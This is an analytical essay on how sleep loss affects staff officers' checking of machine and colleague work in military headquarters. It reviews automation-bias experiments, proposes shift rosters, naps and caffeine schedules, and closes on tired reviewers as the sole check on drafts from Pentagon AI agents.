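Both checkers in the calculations above were people reading other people's work, but officers also have to judge answers from machines. Psychologists call it automation bias when someone follows a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately, or despite contrary evidence. Complacency is monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. In an experiment published in 2011, Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology found that a night without sleep made people less prone to both, even though one might expect tired people to accept a machine's answers more readily.

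### A life-support system with hidden readings

Thirty-two engineering students supervised a computer simulation of a life-support system. The system ran itself until something broke, such as a valve that began to leak. An alarm then came on, and the student had to identify the cause and send the right repair order. The repair took a minute, during which the student controlled the affected part by hand. The alarm light turned green after a correct order but stayed red after a wrong one, in which case the student had to keep controlling the system until they found the real fault.

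As side tasks, the students recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and confirmed a radio link by clicking on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

For part of each session, an automated aid told the student what had gone wrong. For half of the students, the aid only named the fault, so they still chose the repair and did the manual control themselves. For the others, it also carried out the whole repair once they had confirmed its diagnosis.

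The screen hid the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs until the student clicked on one, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. This let the computer log what each student looked at before the student sent the first repair order. Two to four specific readings were enough to verify most diagnoses (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). The researchers measured checking by the percentage of the necessary readings that a student opened, and by the time between the alarm and the first repair order. A student who opened two of three necessary readings before approving a diagnosis scored 67%.

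### Thirty-six right diagnoses and one wrong one

Each student had four hours of training and passed a practical test before the first session. The daytime session ran from 1000 to 1400, and the night session ran from 0400 to 0800. The students had got up at 0800 the morning before the night session, so they had been awake for 20 hours when it began. The two sessions were a week apart, and half of the students did the night session first.

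Each session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The students worked without the aid in the first and last blocks and with it in the middle three. The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 faults in those three blocks in the first session, and all 18 again in the second. An extra fault then occurred at the end of the second session's fourth block, and the aid gave the wrong diagnosis. Sixteen students experienced this failure during the day and 16 at night.

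The researchers had told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check a diagnosis before ordering a repair. None of the students knew that the aid would fail. The researchers counted students as following the wrong diagnosis if they acted on it. Psychologists call this a commission error.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
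| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Self-rated sleepiness, from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Average reaction time on the vigilance test | 293 milliseconds | 309 milliseconds |

The students checked more thoroughly at night. They opened more of the readings they needed, so slowness alone does not explain the extra three seconds. The level of automation did not affect how much they checked or how many of them followed the wrong diagnosis.

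Among the students who encountered the failure during the day, the nine who caught it had opened every necessary reading. The seven who followed the aid had opened an average of 61.5% of them, and had checked less and less as the session went on. At night, checking stayed high.

The tired students caught more of the aid's wrong diagnoses without rejecting more of its correct ones. With the aid's help, more than 98% of first repair orders were correct both by day and at night.

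The daytime result is not unusual. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the same kind of task in which 21% and 75% of people followed a wrong diagnosis. The night result is more surprising, but it is based on 16 people. An exact test on the two counts gives about a 4% probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large. If one more student had caught the error by day and one more had missed it at night, that probability would have been about 22%. The two groups also differed in more than tiredness, because everyone who met the failure by day had already done the night session. After struggling through a night with an aid that made no errors, those students may have felt they could relax a week later.

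### What the extra care cost

Checking the diagnosis carefully at night slowed the students on one side task, confirming the radio link. By day, they confirmed it a little faster with the aid than without it. At night, they became slower as the session went on, even with the aid. They still recorded the carbon dioxide level as reliably as they did by day, but they rated the night work as more effortful.

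A second drawback appeared when students lost the aid in the last block. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs had diagnosed faults as quickly at night as by day while they had it. Without it, they took longer at night than by day, and the oxygen level spent more time outside its limits. Students whose aid had only named the fault were slower at night when they first got it, but they then caught up and had no extra trouble at night when they lost it. The statistical evidence for this contrast is borderline, but it suggests that a tool that takes over most of the work may protect a tired officer best on a night shift, but only until it stops working.

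### Protecting the main task

The Berlin researchers explain their results with a theory by the psychologist Robert Hockey. In his account, people under strain put in more effort and protect the goal they consider most important, while less important ones slip. Their main work can therefore look normal even when they are close to their limit.

Hockey, Wastell and Sauer had tested this in 1998 on a simplified life-support simulation, with 16 people who worked once after normal sleep and once after a night without any. Sleep loss did not affect performance on the main task, but it changed people's strategies and worsened their performance on side tasks when the computer controlled when they could look at the system. These effects did not appear when people could look whenever they liked, as the Berlin students could. The people who best kept up their performance on the main task also reported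 the largest increases in effort.

Under this account, tiredness could make people check a machine either more or less, depending on whether they regard checking as part of the main task or as an extra. In the 1998 study and a later one on night work by Sauer and colleagues, tired people gathered information in less demanding ways. The Berlin researchers therefore thought before their experiment that tired students might save effort by trusting the aid, but they also saw that students worried about making mistakes might check it more.

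That is the important question for a headquarters. The Berlin students' job was to find the fault, and checking the aid was an obvious part of it. An officer who has to get the order out by 0600 may see checking the fuel estimate as an extra task that delays it. In that case, the same theory predicts that checking will decline. The artillery teams' neglect of their background work fits this prediction.

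The Berlin researchers suggest two other reasons for the extra care. Some studies have found that people take fewer risks after up to 36 hours without sleep. The students may also have clicked through the readings to keep themselves awake. If so, the effect may depend on having little else to do, and an officer with a full message queue would not need more activity.

### The NASA study

In the NASA-funded study *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues separated the effects of time of day from those of sleep loss. They tested 49 people on the Berlin simulator at either 0500 or 1700, without keeping anyone up all night. The automated aid gave correct diagnoses in the first two blocks, gave a wrong one in the third and was unavailable in the fourth.

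As in Berlin, people checked more during the circadian low. Before the aid's first failure, the 0500 group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 1700 group. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, the 0500 group also took more steps to verify it than they had for the last correct diagnosis, but the 1700 group did not.

The extra checking did not improve people's repairs. When the aid was right, 89% of the repair orders they sent were correct. When it was wrong, 17% were correct, with no detectable difference between 0500 and 1700. In the last block, when they had no aid, 66% were correct. Wrong advice was therefore associated with much worse repairs than no advice, although by the last block people had had more practice and had seen the aid fail.

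Differences in training may explain why checking helped the Berlin students but not the American volunteers. The Americans learned the simulator from a 30- to 40-minute slide presentation and one short practice block, while the Berlin students trained for four hours and had to pass a test. Opening a reading helps only someone who knows what it should show. A tired officer who checks the map will still approve the wrong bridge if they can't tell which river the route crosses.

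The volunteers also did a second exercise, in which they steered a cursor, managed fuel tanks, answered radio calls and watched for warning lights. Most of their scores were the same at both times of day. But when the steering was difficult, they noticed 85% of the red lights at 1700 and only 64% at 0500. Clegg and colleagues point out that people find watching the lights boring and give it low priority. In the life-support simulation, a conspicuous alarm signalled every fault, so the volunteers never had to notice one unprompted. Neither experiment, then, is evidence that a tired officer would notice the fuel correction in the message queue.

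### Sailors, drone operators and advice from strangers

More recent military evidence also gives little sign that tired people accept more of a machine's errors. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 36 active-duty personnel trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. The operators completed four sessions over about 24 hours awake. In three sessions, an aid circled possible targets and the operators accepted or rejected each one.

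| Sessions with the aid | Rested | 0030 | 0700 next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Confidence in their own false alarms, from 1 to 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Time to finish | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |

The analysis was inconclusive about whether the share of wrong cues that operators accepted had fallen or stayed the same. Their trust in the aid fell, but they used it much as before. They also became more confident in their false alarms, though not in their correct detections, so their calibration got slightly worse.

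Unlike the Berlin students, these operators worked faster as the night went on. They may have been getting better with practice or wanted to finish. Nobody did the task at night without the aid, so the study can't show whether the aid kept their performance steady. Smith and colleagues think the operators' expertise is a more likely reason than the aid, because operators in an earlier study also performed steadily through the night without one.

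Two studies of drone operation suggest that tiredness makes people more sensitive to how reliable a machine is. Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, found that people relied less on automation the longer they worked, but that the drop was smaller when the automation was reliable. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 Army operators a target-finding aid after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The aid was 90% accurate for half of them and 70% accurate for the rest. Operators trusted the more accurate aid more than the less accurate one, by 0.4 points among the least tired and 5 points among the most tired.

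The Army result is weak, however. Dividing 22 people between two aids and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average, and the standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the aids. The operators also rated their fatigue after the mission, so a bad aid may have tired them out. Relying less on an aid isn't always an improvement. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people may stop using an aid because monitoring it takes effort, and they would then also lose its good advice.

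Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) found the opposite of the Berlin result in an experiment on advice from people. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, they asked 96 students, about half of whom had been awake for 24 hours, to estimate the distances between European cities. After a first guess, each student saw an earlier participant's estimate and could revise their answer. Rested students moved 34% of the way towards the advice, and sleep-deprived students moved 43%. If the first guess was 400 kilometres and the advice was 500, a rested student would typically answer 434 kilometres and a sleep-deprived student 443.

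Most of the difference came from the worse of two advisers. The students knew that one had ranked 7th out of 100 people and the other 52nd. Sleepless students moved their guesses 34% of the way towards the 52nd-ranked adviser's, and rested students 22%. The difference for the better adviser was not statistically significant. The sleepless students' greater reliance on the worse adviser does not necessarily show poor judgment, because it is often sensible to give some weight to an adviser about as accurate as oneself. That adviser was wrong by 55% on average, and the sleepless students' own first guesses by 52%.

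The most important difference between this experiment and the Berlin one is probably that the students estimating distances had no map or other way to check the advice, so they could only decide how far to trust the adviser. The Berlin students could check whether the aid was right. Tired people may work harder at verification when they can see how to do it, and rely more on others when they can't. No single experiment has yet compared the two situations.

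### Which of these conditions a headquarters shares

| In the Berlin experiment | In a headquarters at night |
|---|---|
| The researchers warned people to check | A commander can do the same |
| The aid was nearly always right | Probably true of most routine estimates |
| Two to four known readings verified most diagnoses | True of a total with its source figures beside it, but seldom of a claim about terrain or the enemy |
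| An alarm announced every case | True of a document that needs a signature, but not of a line in a message queue |
| A red light exposed a wrong repair within about a minute | An error may surface hours later or never |
| A new fault came about every seven minutes | True only of a quiet shift |
| People had been awake for 20 to 24 hours, on one night | True of the first night |

The result therefore applies best to number checks. An officer who has the three battalions' fuel requirements on the same screen as the total is in much the same position as a Berlin student, and on the first night may well check more carefully than usual. Catching the wrong bridge is different, because the officer has no cue on the screen to look at the river. The Berlin experiment measured thoroughness as the share of necessary readings that people opened, and nobody has listed the necessary readings for a plausibility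 check or for much of what a language model might write for a staff.

A warning may also be less effective in a headquarters than it was in the laboratory. The Berlin researchers gave theirs just before the first session, to people with nothing else to attend to. A line in a standing order telling officers to verify automated estimates may go unread at 0400. In *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue in the perception of task* (Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues, 2018), students who had been awake all night were more likely to skip instructions than students who had slept at home.

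Feedback probably mattered too. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which people solved puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes gave faulty advice. They rejected 20% of the faulty advice under ordinary conditions, and 42% when they got immediate feedback and a small bonus for right answers. They had not lost sleep, and the experiment combined the feedback with the bonus, so it doesn't separate their effects. But the Berlin students had similar feedback from the alarm light throughout, which staff officers mostly lack.

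Time pressure could eliminate the benefit. The extra care in Berlin took three seconds per fault, or about 19 seconds in a 40-minute block. If a staff officer's checks lengthened in the same proportion, twelve four-minute checks an hour would take almost 56 minutes instead of 48. An officer with that workload would have to drop some work, possibly the checks themselves.

The students were also only moderately sleepy. Their average rating was just above the middle of the scale, and their reactions were about 5% slower than by day. The aid failed at the end of the fourth block, which must have been close to 0700 or later, when the circadian low was already passing. The players in the business game, who had been awake for longer, did badly even though they tried hard. Greater effort may hide the effects of one lost night, but it would be unwise to rely on it after a second, or at the end of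 a week of short nights.

Because each student met only one failure, the experiment can't show how tired people cope with a machine that is wrong several times a night. A first failure is a hard test in one respect, because people have had no reason to doubt the machine. Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct answers does, and in the NASA study the 0500 and 1700 groups monitored the system about equally once the aid had failed. An officer who has already caught one bad estimate may therefore be more alert to the next. But repeated failures also require repeated checks, which take more effort.

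Experience may not make up for poor conditions for checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% and 20% correctly. The radiologists could see the whole image and had not lost sleep, yet many still followed wrong suggestions, so even an expert may not use the evidence on the screen.

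## Arranging sleep and shifts so that checkers can check

The students in Berlin checked carefully at night after missing one night's sleep. To get the same care on the fifth night of an operation, a headquarters has to plan its officers' sleep before the first night. For example, a hypothetical brigade headquarters expects to fight for five days. At every hour it needs two people who can catch errors, one for logistics and one for operations, including routes and the map.

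### How many shifts

The U.S. Army's *A Leader's Guide to Soldier Health and Fitness* (2016), whose sleep advice came from Walter Reed, recommends eight hours on duty and 16 off or, failing that, 12 on and 12 off. Twelve and 12 is better than six and six, although the total hours are the same, because people need one long break to sleep, eat, wash and look after their equipment. The cycle should also add up to 24 hours. Six on and 12 off gives people plenty of time off, but each shift starts six hours earlier by the clock than the last.

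Covering two posts takes six qualified officers with three shifts a day, or four with two. This headquarters has five, so it has to use two 12-hour shifts, with one officer to spare. With only three, it would probably do better to close one desk overnight and leave non-urgent work until morning.

Most of the staff may not need a night shift. *Ten Years Observing Command And Control* argues that planners rarely have as much as 16 hours' work in 24, so one shift can do nearly all the planning. Only a few people are needed around the clock, to run the current battle. This is an observer's opinion, but if it is right, a headquarters that seems to have too few officers could first look for night checkers among its planners.

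### A roster for five officers

| Officer | On duty | In bed | Hours in bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, logistics by day | 0800–2000 | 2200–0600 | 8 |
| B, logistics by night | 2000–0800 | 0930–1630 | 7 |
| C, operations by day | 1000–2200 | 2330–0730 | 8 |
| D, operations by night | 2200–1000 | 1130–1830 | 7 |
| E, evening reader and reserve | 1400–0000 | 0130–0900 | 7.5 |

The two posts change shifts two hours apart, so one desk always has somebody in the middle of a shift. Everyone is awake for at least two hours before starting work. E is on duty during both evening changeovers and can replace anyone who loses a night's sleep.

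B and D have the worst schedule for sleep. According to the Army guide, people sleep best between 2300 and 0700 and have trouble falling asleep in the late morning, which is when these two go to bed. They may get only five or six hours of sleep from seven in bed, and even people on permanent night shifts never adapt completely. The guide recommends wearing sunglasses from sunrise until bedtime and tells commanders to keep briefings, meals and routine maintenance out of the night shift's sleeping hours. For example, a 1300 conference for all officers would wake both night checkers.

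The first night is a special problem because B and D will have been on a daytime schedule. The U.S. Department of Defense advises people about to work at night to sleep that morning until they wake naturally, then nap in the afternoon. Belenky and colleagues' 1987 review cites an experiment in which a four-hour nap in the early evening improved performance after a night awake. In another, naps early in a period of sleep loss helped more than later ones, whatever the time of day. B and D should therefore go to bed on the first afternoon, even though they will feel least tired then and the headquarters will probably be at its busiest.

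When there isn't enough sleep for everyone, the Army guide puts leaders whose decisions the mission depends on first. Guards and people who calculate, judge or evaluate information are second, and this group includes all five checkers. People doing purely physical work are last. At the National Training Center, however, people at brigade and battalion level slept least.

### Where they sleep

Sleeping in the operations centre is convenient but may restore little, as the commanders who took four-hour naps there found. The 1987 review cites evidence that sleep loses much of its value when it is disturbed more than once every five minutes. A burst of radio traffic every four minutes would disturb a four-hour sleep 60 times, even if the sleeper never fully woke.

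Noise may have broken up the commanders' sleep, but this is only a hypothesis because nobody recorded their brain waves. Less frequent interruptions seem to do much less harm. In later British trials, four separate one-hour sleeps restored people as well as four hours in a row.

The Walter Reed institute's *Warfighter Fatigue Management Card Pocket Guide* tells units to put the sleeping area away from the working area. The Center for Military Psychiatry and Neuroscience recommends somewhere dark, quiet and cool, and warns people never to nap in front of, behind or underneath a vehicle. The hypothetical headquarters could put up a separate tent for sleeping and post a short list of events that justify waking someone.

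### Naps and the half hour after waking

Sleep inertia usually lasts 15 to 30 minutes, according to the 1987 review. It is worse in people who were already short of sleep and in those who wake during the circadian low. In some experiments, people just woken from recovery sleep did no better than people who had stayed up, and in others they did worse.

An hour's nap at 0430 restored people more than an hour's nap at 2100, but early-morning naps cause the worst sleep inertia. They therefore suit a night-shift officer whom nobody will need until 0600, but not one who may have to approve a change of route at a minute's notice.

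Short naps are a compromise. *Napping Strategy*, from the Canadian Forces' welfare organisation (CFMWS), recommends 10 to 30 minutes, while according to the Walter Reed card even five minutes can help. Five minutes may be too little for someone who isn't very tired, because the lightest stage of sleep has almost no restorative value. The military centre advises taking caffeine just before a short nap, since caffeine takes 15 to 20 minutes to work. B could drink a coffee at 0230, sleep for 20 minutes while D watches both desks, and start checking again at about 0320.

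A sensible rule would be that nobody approves a figure until half an hour after waking, or longer after several bad nights. If a decision can't wait, the officer who is already awake should do the check and ask the one who has just woken only for information.

### Which checks to do when

If a convoy has to leave at 0600, the planners should finish its order by 2000 so that E, who had no part in writing it, can read it that evening. The evening is the time to ask whether the route crosses the right river, because the body clock is promoting wakefulness and B has been up for only a few hours. After midnight, the night pair should have to check only what has changed.

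Between 0300 and 0600, B and D are better suited to checking numbers against source figures placed beside them, the kind of check the Berlin result best supports. They can also take turns at the message queue, switching about every 20 minutes, so that a long watch doesn't make their lapses worse.

The Army guide puts the worst effects of sleep loss later, between 0600 and 0800, which covers the end of B's shift. If that is right, it would be safer for B to log each change as it happens than to try to remember the whole night at 0745.

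### Handing over

In a brigade command post, a senior sergeant called the battle NCO runs the shift change, according to The Company Leader's *The Brigade Battle Captain* (2021). The U.S. Army's *FMI 5-0.1* (2008), an interim manual on running operations, includes a sample shift-change briefing.

A checker needs to know which assumptions changed overnight, which estimates nobody has checked, when someone last updated the map, and what the outgoing officer doubted but never resolved. A general briefing could easily omit these details. The letter-pair experiment is a reason to state every change aloud, even an obvious one.

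The incoming officer should also recompute a few of the totals approved in the last two hours of the previous shift. At a changeover, the more tired person does most of the explaining and the fresher one listens. The experiment on building models from a partner's instructions suggests that this works better than the reverse.

### After a lost night

On the third night, an attack makes the roster unworkable. A, who has been up since 0600, works through the night and the next day, then sleeps for only three hours from 2300. How far can the headquarters rely on A the following morning?

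Schlitter and colleagues studied almost exactly this timetable. They tested 40 healthy adults at 1000 on four successive days. Between tests, the participants went one night without sleep, then spent three hours in bed the next night and eight hours the night after. In each test, they held down a mouse button and released it when a suitable picture appeared. In the easiest version, every picture was suitable. In the second, only pictures of one colour were. In the third, the colour rule was reversed, and the picture also had to show a living thing (for some participants, a non-living one).

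| Errors, compared with the first day | After no sleep | After 3 hours in bed | After 8 hours in bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any picture | More | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| One rule | More | More | No detectable difference |
| Two rules | More | More | No detectable difference |

After the short night, people given two rules still responded to pictures that broke one of them. A mathematical model of decision-making fitted to the results suggested that they took in information more slowly than when rested, but also responded after taking in less of it. Someone approving estimates in that state could be more likely to miss errors.

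The study had no group that slept normally throughout, and each version had only 16 pictures. According to the paper's summary, reaction times recovered after three hours in bed, but in the detailed results they were still slower than on the first day. At the third test, people had been awake since 0200 instead of 0700, which may explain some of the remaining errors. Sorting pictures by two rules is also much simpler than judging a plan.

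Even so, A shouldn't be the only person approving anything complicated that day. E can take over the logistics desk while A helps with simpler work and then gets a full night's sleep. One night may not be quite enough. Schlitter and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which people awake for more than 36 hours needed at least nine hours' sleep to come close to normal on tests of attention and self-control.

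The Army guide says that most soldiers recover from two or three days without sleep with one 12-hour sleep, but may need several nights of seven to eight hours after a long run of short nights. In Walter Reed's week-long experiment, however, three eight-hour nights did not bring people's response speed back to its starting level. The headquarters should therefore not count on B and D being fully rested for another operation three days after this one.

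### Caffeine and prescribed stimulants

The Army guide says that cold air, noise and exercise may briefly make people feel more alert but do not improve their performance. Stimulants improve it, but only for two or three days, and they don't restore every ability. Caffeine therefore can't make up for a bad roster over a five-day operation.

The usual caffeine dose is 200 mg, which *Army Gives Its Official Support to the Time-Honored Practice of Field Napping* (2020) equates to two cups of coffee. For people who will get no sleep, the guide suggests a dose at about midnight and further doses at 0400 and 0800 if necessary. Night workers who sleep by day should take one dose at the start of the shift.

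The Walter Reed card recommends a dose of caffeine every four hours, but none in the six hours before bed. These rules conflict for B, who would take doses at 2000, midnight and 0400 and then try to sleep at 0930. The 0400 dose would help during the circadian low but worsen the next day's sleep. Doses at 2300 and 0300 would help during the low and leave six and a half hours before bed.

The guide also says that caffeine works as well as prescription stimulants, but it gives no figures and does not specify the tasks. If that is true, a headquarters has little reason to risk the overconfidence that a large dose of modafinil caused in the Canadian experiment. Dextroamphetamine did not cause overconfidence, but neither result shows whether the drugs help someone notice an impossible claim.

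Sleeping pills are even harder to fit into this roster. They severely impair a soldier's ability to detect and respond to threats, and the guide requires at least eight hours off work after a dose. B can take that time off on a quiet day, but not if an attack might bring everyone back to their desks.

### Predicting who will be fit to check

Planners can compare rosters in advance with a fatigue-prediction model. Such models generally lower predicted alertness with time awake, raise it with sleep, and adjust it for the time of day. Some also account for sleep inertia or caffeine. The Walter Reed card directs users to an online tool that calculates a caffeine schedule.

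A much simplified model illustrates the method. A fully rested person starts with 100 points, loses one for each hour awake and regains two for each hour asleep. A person who goes a day without sleep therefore loses 24 points, close to the Walter Reed estimate of a quarter. The body clock subtracts nothing at 2100 and 10 points at 0400, matching the 10% daily variation in rested people given in the 1987 review.

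B wakes at 1630 before the first night with 100 points. If B then sleeps only 5.5 hours a day, B loses 18.5 points a day while awake and regains 11 while asleep, a net loss of 7.5. Four days later, B wakes with 70. By 0400, another 11.5 hours awake have reduced this to 58.5, and the adjustment for time of day lowers it to 48.5.

| B's predicted score | At 2100 | At 0400 |
|---|---|---|
| First night | 95.5 | 78.5 |
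| Fifth night, after 7 hours' sleep a day | 83.5 | 66.5 |
| Fifth night, after 5.5 hours' sleep a day | 65.5 | 48.5 |

If the score measures throughput, a table of totals that takes a rested officer 20 minutes to check would take B about 41 minutes at 0400 on the fifth night and 31 minutes at 2100. By the fifth night, another hour and a half of sleep a day adds 18 points, and moving the check from 0400 to 2100 adds 17. A commander who can't make one of these changes may be able to make the other.

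The simple model's weights are invented, but its results are not far from U.S. Navy guidance, which states that after 18 hours awake, sailors work at 75% of their normal effectiveness or less. The model gives 82%, or 72% if the eighteenth hour falls at 0400. It probably underestimates performance over a long run of short nights, because response speed levelled off in two of Walter Reed's sleep-restricted groups. It may overestimate performance in the early morning, since the 1987 review puts the daily variation at 20 to 40% in people who have lost a lot of sleep.

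People also differ a great deal in how well they tolerate sleep loss. *DOD highlights research to tackle warfighter fatigue* (Lagasse, 2024) reports that Jaques Reifman's Army team could distinguish vulnerable people from resilient ones by their brain waves in the first part of the night. The team was still developing a way to predict a given person's vulnerability. Until that is possible, a score of 66.5 is only an average, and B may do much better or worse.

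The choice of test is a more serious limitation for this headquarters. Reifman's team measured people's vulnerability with the psychomotor vigilance test, and a model based on such scores predicts slow reactions and lapses. It could lead planners to judge A fit too early, because in the French experiment errors on the simplest task had disappeared after three hours in bed, while errors on tasks with rules had not. A model can help decide who should watch the message queue at 0400, but it is little help in predicting who would notice the wrong bridge.

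Direct measurement may eventually replace some of this guesswork. Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, found that several bodily signals, especially pupil size, responded to fatigue during laboratory tasks and simulated flight. They conclude that the method is ready for trials in more realistic settings. They study helicopter pilots, and nobody has yet shown that measuring pupil size can identify a staff officer whose judgment is failing.

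### What the rules require and whether forces follow them

The main American rule, a Department of Defense instruction updated in 2022, requires the services to build at least seven hours of sleep in every 24 into duty schedules, training plans and battle plans. They must also plan time for recovery. Both requirements apply only as far as the mission permits. The Army's fitness manual encourages naps during continuous operations, and the Canadian guidance also recommends at least seven hours of sleep in every 24.

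Some jobs have firmer limits. Army air traffic controllers normally work eight hours and never more than ten, and military drivers must have the chance to rest for eight consecutive hours a day. Army assault helicopter battalions are supposed to start a sleep plan within four hours of occupying a main command post. These examples come from *Military Readiness* (2024), a report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. None of the report's examples limits the hours of staff officers who check orders.

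GAO's auditors found that officials in all four services they examined had not heard of the instruction or of their duties under it. In surveys between 2005 and 2018, most service members reported sleeping six hours a night or less. In the Army's annual survey, only 34 to 39% of active-duty soldiers reported seven or more hours on work nights. GAO also surveyed people in tiring jobs such as flying and missile duty. Of the 190 officers who answered, 26% slept less than six hours, but too few people replied for the result to represent the whole force.

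By February 2026, the Pentagon had carried out seven of GAO's nine recommendations. It had named a working group to oversee the subject, and each service had named a responsible office. The two recommendations still open concern listing research projects and using the list to avoid duplication. The changes so far are administrative progress, but they don't show that service members are sleeping more.

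Official claims about the harm from sleep loss also need care. Lagasse repeats an Army finding that combat effectiveness can drop by up to 85% in people who sleep four hours a night, but doesn't name the task or the number of nights. Haslam's infantrymen, who also slept four hours a night, reasoned about 20% below their rested level, except just after waking. A commander who has seen soldiers cope on four hours may dismiss the 85% figure and, with it, sound advice about sleep.

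### Why commanders resist

Manning blamed a belief that going without sleep shows superiority. A 2021 Stars and Stripes headline, "Sleep deprivation hurts military readiness despite anti-sleep culture, Pentagon study says," suggests that the belief survives. But commanders also have practical reasons to keep people awake.

The most serious obstacle is a shortage of qualified people. If only two officers in a brigade understand the fuel figures, rearranging shifts won't provide a third. GAO's *Lack of Sleep Has Left Our Military Less Combat Ready* lists staffing shortages among the causes of fatigue in the Navy. The shortage may also get worse. Small Wars Journal (2025) notes that for two decades American divisions could leave their command posts in one place and fill them with large staffs. A smaller headquarters that keeps moving will have fewer spare officers and fewer quiet tents to sleep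 in.

Two officers can still work 12 hours each, which is much better than both working 18. Checking numbers is easier to teach than judging terrain, so a sergeant who can recompute totals from the source figures could take over part of the night's checking while the officers check the claims that need their experience.

The other practical reason is continuity. An officer who has followed the battle since morning knows things that aren't in any log, and every handover loses some of them. Three shifts mean three handovers a day at each desk instead of two. *Ten Years Observing Command And Control* points out that a larger group also takes longer to brief, so adding people doesn't solve this.

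Staggered shifts reduce the information lost at handovers but don't eliminate the loss. Keeping the same officer on duty is also risky. Tired people in the business game had trouble grasping an updated situation, and someone who has followed events for 30 hours may be relying on outdated information. None of the studies compares errors caused by handovers with errors caused by staying on. A headquarters could make a rough comparison during an exercise by planting the same wrong figures and impossible claims just after a changeover and late in a long shift, then counting how many officers miss each time.

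## Tired staffs as the only check on work by AI agents

The night checkers in that roster read estimates their colleagues had written. In the American armed forces, AI agents now draft some of these estimates, and the officer who reads a draft may be the only person to check it before it goes to the commander.

### How much staff work agents do

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal where its personnel can use commercial language models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official that same week.

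People can also build their own agents on the portal without writing code. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that they made more than 103,000 in under five weeks last spring and were using them about 180,000 times a week. Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports or staff estimates, which formally state what an operation will require. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored, puts the total at more than half a million since the launch. That vendor's count doesn't show how many are still in use.

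Most of this is office work on unclassified networks. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said he was talking about "the average employee", not troops in Central Command. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a planner at the Pentagon, writes that staff officers there do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956.

AI agents are getting closer to field headquarters, though. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Pentagon team is streamlining work for the XVIII Airborne Corps and for the 82nd Airborne Division, whose artillery teams took part in the 1977 study. Officials also plan to put the most capable models on secret and top-secret networks.

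In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises that commanders will remain in charge of every decision. But the announcement is weak evidence that the agents are in use. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network.

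Kane and Chaudhry also write that Central Command used the language model Claude, through targeting software called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Michael, however, says that people still draw up target lists without AI, and that AI could then help them decide when to strike. Either way, 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, slightly faster than messages reached the students in the Canadian simulation. A large headquarters can divide that work among many officers, but some of them will be working at 0400.

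The official safeguards mostly apply to the tools, not to each document. The Pentagon tests the reliability of its AI workflows and authorises agents under its security rules, but neither step shows whether a given fuel estimate names the right bridge. The only check on individual documents that Breaking Defense mentions is that users are supposed to review each draft before submitting it. A headquarters may add others, such as a second signature. But a defence intelligence official said in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

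Few GenAI.mil users had training, either. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that 50,000 people had signed up for training by June, or about one user in thirty.

### What changes for a tired reviewer

When people write the estimates, the drafter and the checker are both tired and slow by 0400, so unread work piles up more slowly than it would if only the checker were tired. An AI agent drafts as fast at night as it does during the day. *Sleep Disturbance Implications for Modern Military Operations* (Lindsay and Dyche, 2012) raised a similar problem: military information systems run around the clock, but the people who use them need sleep, and there was little research on how sleep loss affects such information-heavy work.

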